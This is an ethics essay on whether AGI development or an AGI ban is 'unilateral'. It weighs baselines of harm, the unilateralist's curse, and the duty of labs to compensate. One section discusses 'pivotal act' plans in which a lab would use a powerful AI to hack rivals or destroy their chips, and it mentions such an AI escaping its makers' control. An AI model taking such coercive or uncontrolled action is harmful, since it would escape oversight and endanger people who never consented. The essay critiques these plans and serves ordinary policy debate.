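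Häggström demands that companies get the population's collective consent before they build AGI, which makes not building the default. He is more direct about this default when he discusses safety, where he puts the burden on developers to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. He adds that even if the companies' plans succeed, they are likely to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society, which seems unjust without democratic consent. A defender of the labs could ask for the same collective consent before anyone forbids AGI.

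This problem doesn't arise in medicine, because everyone agrees on what follows when a patient refuses surgery. The surgeon doesn't operate, and the disease takes its course. We accept this default because the patient's body is her own, so the surgeon needs her permission, and not because consent itself supplies a neutral starting point. The claim that the labs must ask Ana before building AGI, while nobody needs to ask the sick man before leaving it unbuilt, likewise depends on a prior view about what belongs to each of them.

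A ban on AGI stops researchers from working and patients from accepting treatments they want, so people who take self-ownership seriously need a reason for it. They would have no good reason if AGI could endanger only those who volunteered for it. The case for stopping the firms over a patient's objection depends on the danger reaching people who have not volunteered, and the firms have no way of confining it to those who have.

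## Testing the claim under each baseline

If governments close the three firms, they settle the sick man's prospects without asking him, and if they leave the firms alone, the firms settle Ana's. But people who say that every option concerning AGI is unilateral may mean any of three things, because they use the word for three kinds of act:

- an *unconsented* act affects people who did not agree to it
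- an *imposed* act leaves such people worse off than a baseline
- a *single-handed* act brings about an outcome that one actor can bring about alone

Someone who secretly pays off a stranger's debts acts alone and without consent but imposes nothing, since the stranger is better off. A parliament that closes a polluting factory imposes a loss on the workers, but no member could have closed it alone.

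### Acts that somebody would veto

Nearly every important act affects people who did not consent to it. A couple who have a child, for example, affect her future teachers, neighbours and colleagues, none of whom agreed to it.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you are about to press a button that launches an AGI aligned with your values. First, everyone alive walks past you one by one. Each person hears a calm explanation of what the button does and gets a gun, with permission to shoot you if there is no other way to stop you. You may press the button only after the last person has passed. The paper's guess is that you would be dead before the hundredth person, because some people would object to the end of work, others to the end of death, and many would risk their lives for a belief you were about to override.

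Now suppose the button bans AGI forever. The queue would include people with fatal diseases and their parents, and somebody would presumably shoot you, though perhaps later than with the first button. So if "unilateral" means without everyone's consent, the claim is true under every baseline, but it is also true of most things that governments and companies do. The two buttons could still differ greatly in degree, since a hundred times as many people might shoot you over one as over the other.

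### Who ends up worse off

Whether an option is imposed does depend on the baseline. The table compares five options, with Ana's and the sick man's chances of surviving the next twenty years in brackets. Two options need new invented figures. If governments enforce a ban, Ana's chance is 97% rather than 98%, because they might have to go to war over it. In the last option, firm A builds a very capable AI, uses it to destroy B's and C's computers, and then continues alone more slowly. The figures in that row assume the plan works.

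Each cell names whoever ends up worse off than the baseline.

| Option (Ana, sick man) | Historical: before any firm opened (99%, 5%) | Counterfactual, or present course continued (90%, 30%) | Present state held fixed (98%, 5%) | Mixed (98%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carries on, like B and C (90%, 30%) | Ana | nobody | Ana | Ana |
| A alone stops (89%, 29%) | Ana | both | Ana | both |
| All three stop by agreement (98%, 5%) | Ana | sick man | nobody | sick man |
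| Governments enforce a ban (97%, 5%) | Ana | sick man | Ana | both |
| A forcibly halts B and C (95%, 25%) | Ana | sick man | Ana | both |

The counterfactual and present-course baselines share a column because they give the same answers. The baselines themselves differ only in the first row, where the counterfactual is that A closes. A's work leaves both people one point better off than if A closed, and as well off as on the present course.

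Every option leaves somebody worse off in only two of the columns, the historical and the mixed.

The historical column does little to support the labs. When all three firms stop, Ana is still a point worse off than before they opened, but only because other people can use what the firms discovered. The firms caused that loss, not the agreement to stop. It would also be more natural to judge the agreement against the day before it, when Ana's chance was 90% and the sick man's was 30%. With that baseline, the historical column matches the counterfactual one.

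In the counterfactual column, continuing is the only option for A that leaves nobody worse off, but only because A is assessed separately from B and C.

If the present state is the baseline, the agreement to stop is the only option that leaves nobody worse off. An option that gives people exactly what a baseline describes cannot leave them below it, so wherever people can still bring a baseline about, at least one option is not imposed. Denying special standing to a world without frontier labs is therefore not enough to establish the claim. If the present course is the baseline, the claim still fails, because building is then the option that is not imposed.

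The table does support the weaker claim that each option leaves somebody worse off on at least one baseline. It does not follow that every option leaves somebody worse off on the same baseline, just as everybody's having a mother does not mean that everybody has the same mother.

The mixed column does contain such a baseline, because it combines two defaults and no option can meet both of them. But anyone who relies on it must accept that Ana is entitled to safety from the firms, and if she is, the firms need a justification for endangering her.

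### What one firm can do alone

Whether an act is single-handed doesn't depend on whether we compare Ana's prospects with her past, her present or a world without the firms. One firm with enough money and talent may be able to build AGI alone, but it can't ensure that nobody builds AGI just by holding back, because every other capable developer would have to hold back as well.

An older example comes from Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Any one of many people could have introduced rabbits, so keeping them out would have required restraint from all of them.

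Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin's rabbits to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that N actors could each undertake some project alone, and that all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

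1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that building AGI now would be a mistake, and that five firms each have an independent 20% chance of building it anyway. Although each firm will probably hold back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten firms it would be 89%.

The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders estimate the value of an oil field independently, the highest bidder is the most likely to have overestimated it. Similarly, the most optimistic firm decides whether anybody builds AGI, even if the average firm judges correctly. The curse doesn't require greed or bias, so a firm can't avoid it by having good motives.

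Bostrom and colleagues set the zero point at the project not happening. This doesn't make it a privileged default, because they need only the difference in value between two outcomes, which we can measure from either one. Suppose the project is instead a moratorium on AGI that holds only if all five firms keep to it. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that the moratorium fails is again 67%. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases, in which any one actor can *spoil* a joint project. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess Hel will release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. Whichever way we describe the choice, the error favours building, because AGI goes unbuilt only if all five firms refrain.

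They do rely on a factual default, that the project doesn't happen if none of the actors undertakes it. If an uncounted sixth developer would build AGI anyway, the other five can't prevent it by refraining. The model also differs from the labs' situation in two ways. It assumes that a project's value is the same whoever undertakes it, while A's case depends on A being more careful than C. And it covers only whether at least one actor goes ahead, while Ana's risk depends on how many do. The model therefore fits the founders of the first lab better than the founders of later ones, who joined a project that someone else had begun.

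### Thinking about why the others refrained

The unilateralist's curse affects actors who follow their own first judgment. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, describes how a more careful actor would think. Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. One who favours publishing should notice that his choice matters only if none of his colleagues would publish, in which case they presumably all think it a bad idea.

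Suppose publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. The scientist's own favourable impression multiplies the odds that publishing is good by three, and each of the four unfavourable impressions divides them by three. The resulting odds are 1 to 27, a chance of less than 4%, so he should not publish.

However, this reasoning undermines itself, because if every scientist keeps quiet whatever he thinks, nobody can infer anything from the others' silence, and each should trust his own impression after all. In the stable outcome the post derives, scientists with a favourable impression publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, and with publishing a harmful discovery as bad as withholding a useful one, each of them publishes about 15% of the time. Careful reasoning therefore reduces the curse without removing it, as the chance that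 somebody publishes a harmful discovery falls from 99%, if all follow their first impressions, to about 43%.

A majority vote works much better. If each of the five firms has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring AGI, the chance that at least one does is 67%, but the chance that at least three do is about 6%. Bostrom and colleagues propose majority voting as one remedy, though they see a difficulty in deciding who gets a vote. A vote among only those able to undertake a project would favour going ahead, because it would leave out people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote among AGI labs, for example, would exclude every researcher who chose not to found one.

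*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and visionaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone else, and that it isn't clear the world would have done better if they had deferred to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes more easily than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse partly corrected that error. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), added that humanity may simply have been lucky, since its many inventions may have amounted to a single large bet on science that happened to pay off. The historical record is an especially poor guide to extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a bet that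 killed everyone.

### When one actor can block as well as act

Suppose instead that AGI needs the approval of all five firms. Mistakes would then tend to prevent good projects. If a project would be good, and each firm independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it bad, the chance that at least one firm blocks it is 67%. If all eight billion people had a veto, and each independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a good project by mistake, somebody would still block it 99.97% of the time.

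If each firm can both build AGI and shut down what the others have built, the result depends on which act lasts. If a shutdown is permanent, a harmful project survives only if all five firms misjudge it, a chance of about 1 in 3,000, but at least one firm stops a good project 67% of the time. If nobody can shut down an AGI once it is running, builders have the advantage again. If neither act lasts, the firms may build and destroy in turn, the sort of costly tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues mention.

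A power to block can also benefit outsiders. The 2013 draft, but not the published version, gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. Any boss can wreck the cartel by withdrawing, and everyone else is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. If AGI required all three firms to work together, Ana might be glad that each could walk out, while the sick man would hope that none did.

### Forcing everyone else to stop

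In the last row of the table, A builds a powerful AI and uses it to stop its rivals. This would keep all of them from building AGI, which no firm can do just by refraining from building it. Andrew Critch criticises such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others, perhaps by hacking them, destroying their chips with tiny robots, or threatening them. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects kept running, one would eventually build an unsafe AGI.

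Critch accepts both points but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because the lab need not do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can then help regulate the field. Critch would like humanity to have a way to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, and objects only to AGI developers being the ones who plan to use it.

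He also argues that such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A lab that means to destroy its rivals' property has to hire people who are willing to do that, and they may come to distrust outsiders and then one another. As staff leave, other labs hear of the plan, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the lab gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* predicts that governments will react in the same way, and may strike first, even if they believe that the AGI will do exactly what its makers want.

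These costs can change the answer for Ana. Suppose her chance of survival is 95% if A's plan works and 80% if it fails, for example because the AI escapes A's control or the attack starts a war. Her chance is 90% if A simply carries on. If p is the probability that the plan works, it helps her only if

95p + 80(1 − p) > 90,

so p must exceed two thirds. Now suppose that the rivals' fear costs her two points whether or not the plan works. The condition becomes 93p + 78(1 − p) > 90, and p must exceed 80%. Somebody who calculated only from the day of the attack would miss those two points.

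Critch's critics mostly doubted that anyone else would act. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. They argued that a lab gains little by saying the job belongs to the United Nations if it can't persuade the United Nations to care. Others compared AGI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had still not banned this research in 2022, even though everyone understands the danger of a plague and nobody stands to make a fortune from the work. The critics thought a single actor was so much more likely to succeed than a coalition that acting alone was worth the hostility it would provoke. Critch replied that they were still judging the act in isolation from the years of preparation before it.

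Another commenter asked why the first safe AGI would need to halt anyone. It might protect people while other projects continued, for instance by developing vaccines or deterring attacks. If that is possible, the case for a forcible halt fails, whether a lab or a coalition would carry it out.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests reaching a similar result through many actors. He imagines several states and companies each building part of a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written of burning all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, asked what violence Critch had in mind against countries that refused to have their computers monitored, and who would control the network. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer.

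Critch and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Critch objects to single-handed plans, which his network is not. Yudkowsky asks about imposition, and a country that refuses to join may face as much force from a coalition as from a lab. The sick man's chance also falls from 30% to 5% whether one government enforces a ban or a hundred do. A coalition does offer some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because several governments have to misjudge the danger before it acts by mistake. It may also frighten rivals less than a lab that could strike without warning.

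The last row also makes A look better than it should. Governments would treat a firm that had destroyed other people's computers as an enemy, and its rivals would start to rebuild. To keep its rivals from succeeding, A would need something like the power of a world government for years. The 95% is Ana's chance of surviving and doesn't include how she would fare under A's rule.

### The drunk driver

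A defender of the labs might hold that no baseline is privileged, but this view must also apply to ordinary dangerous conduct. Suppose a man gets drunk at a party and drives a friend home, endangering everybody on the road. If he had refused, his friend would have had to walk, which she had not agreed to. Either choice affects people without their consent and leaves somebody worse off than the other choice would. If that excused the labs, it would excuse the driver too.

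Like Norcross with his hundred buttons, the defender can condemn the driver by comparing outcomes, without a default. *Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum 2025) describes theories on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences. The drive saves the friend a walk but puts lives at risk, so staying at the party looks better. But on these theories, actual consequences determine whether an act is right, so they may clear a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. The defender would do better to compare *expected* consequences, given what the driver knew when he set off.

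This is a good reply, but it means the defender can no longer dismiss Ana's complaint by pointing out that every option is unilateral, since that point did not help the driver. He still has to argue that the expected benefits of building AGI outweigh the danger and that no safer course would do better.

The defender could instead say that the driver breaks a law that everyone relies on, including the driver, and that no such law covers AGI. But this reintroduces a default, now set by law, so the defender would have to accept a different one as soon as governments banned the work. It also implies that driving drunk wasn't wrong before it was illegal.

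He could also point to the size of the benefits. If the friend were dying and the man were the only person who could get her to hospital, many people would forgive him for driving, but probably not if the journey had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the town. Her need gives him a reason to drive, but the people in the streets still have a complaint against him.

Firm A's defence resembles that of a drunk man who drives because an even drunker friend otherwise would. He might be right to do it, but driving drunk still needs a justification. Similarly, a lab that says somebody else would build AGI accepts the default that endangering people needs a justification, and claims to have one. We can then ask whether it tried to stop others from building AGI, as the man could have tried to take his friend's keys.

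### Blame for a world that is gone

Nobody can now choose the world in which frontier labs never existed and Ana's chance of survival is 99%. When deciding what to do next, governments and firms should compare only the options still open.

The world without labs can still be the right baseline for blame and compensation, even though it is no longer available. When a driver breaks a cyclist's leg, a court decides what the driver owes by asking how the cyclist would have fared without the accident. If a baseline had to be available, nobody would owe compensation for past damage.

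A baseline that includes only the options that remain would also reward haste. A firm that expected a ban could improve its position by building as much as possible first, because any danger it had created would become part of the baseline for the next decision.

A can have a good reason to carry on and still owe Ana something for the danger, like the man who knocked away the drink he had poisoned. The debt is much harder to work out for AGI than for a broken leg. Suppose Ana would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and that her price rises in proportion to the risk. The three firms added nine percentage points of risk, so they would owe her $900,000, and $7.2 quadrillion in total if all eight billion people asked for the same. Even if the average person asked for a hundredth as much, the total would be $72 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. The firms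 can't pay that, but they could do something for the people they endanger by spending more on safety, accepting outside control or supporting a law that binds them all. A firm that could never pay for the damage it risks also has a stronger reason to ask people's permission first.

The sick man may have a claim of his own if governments close the firms. He is no worse off than if the firms had never opened, since his chance would have been 5% then too. But he may have made plans based on the 30% chance, which the ban takes away to protect other people. Governments could respond, for instance, by funding ordinary research into his disease.

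Blame depends on what someone could have foreseen as well as on the damage. A founder who could not have known that his lab would start a race might owe compensation without deserving blame, as a careful driver may owe something for an accident. That excuse is weaker for anyone who founded a frontier lab after May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning about extinction from AI.
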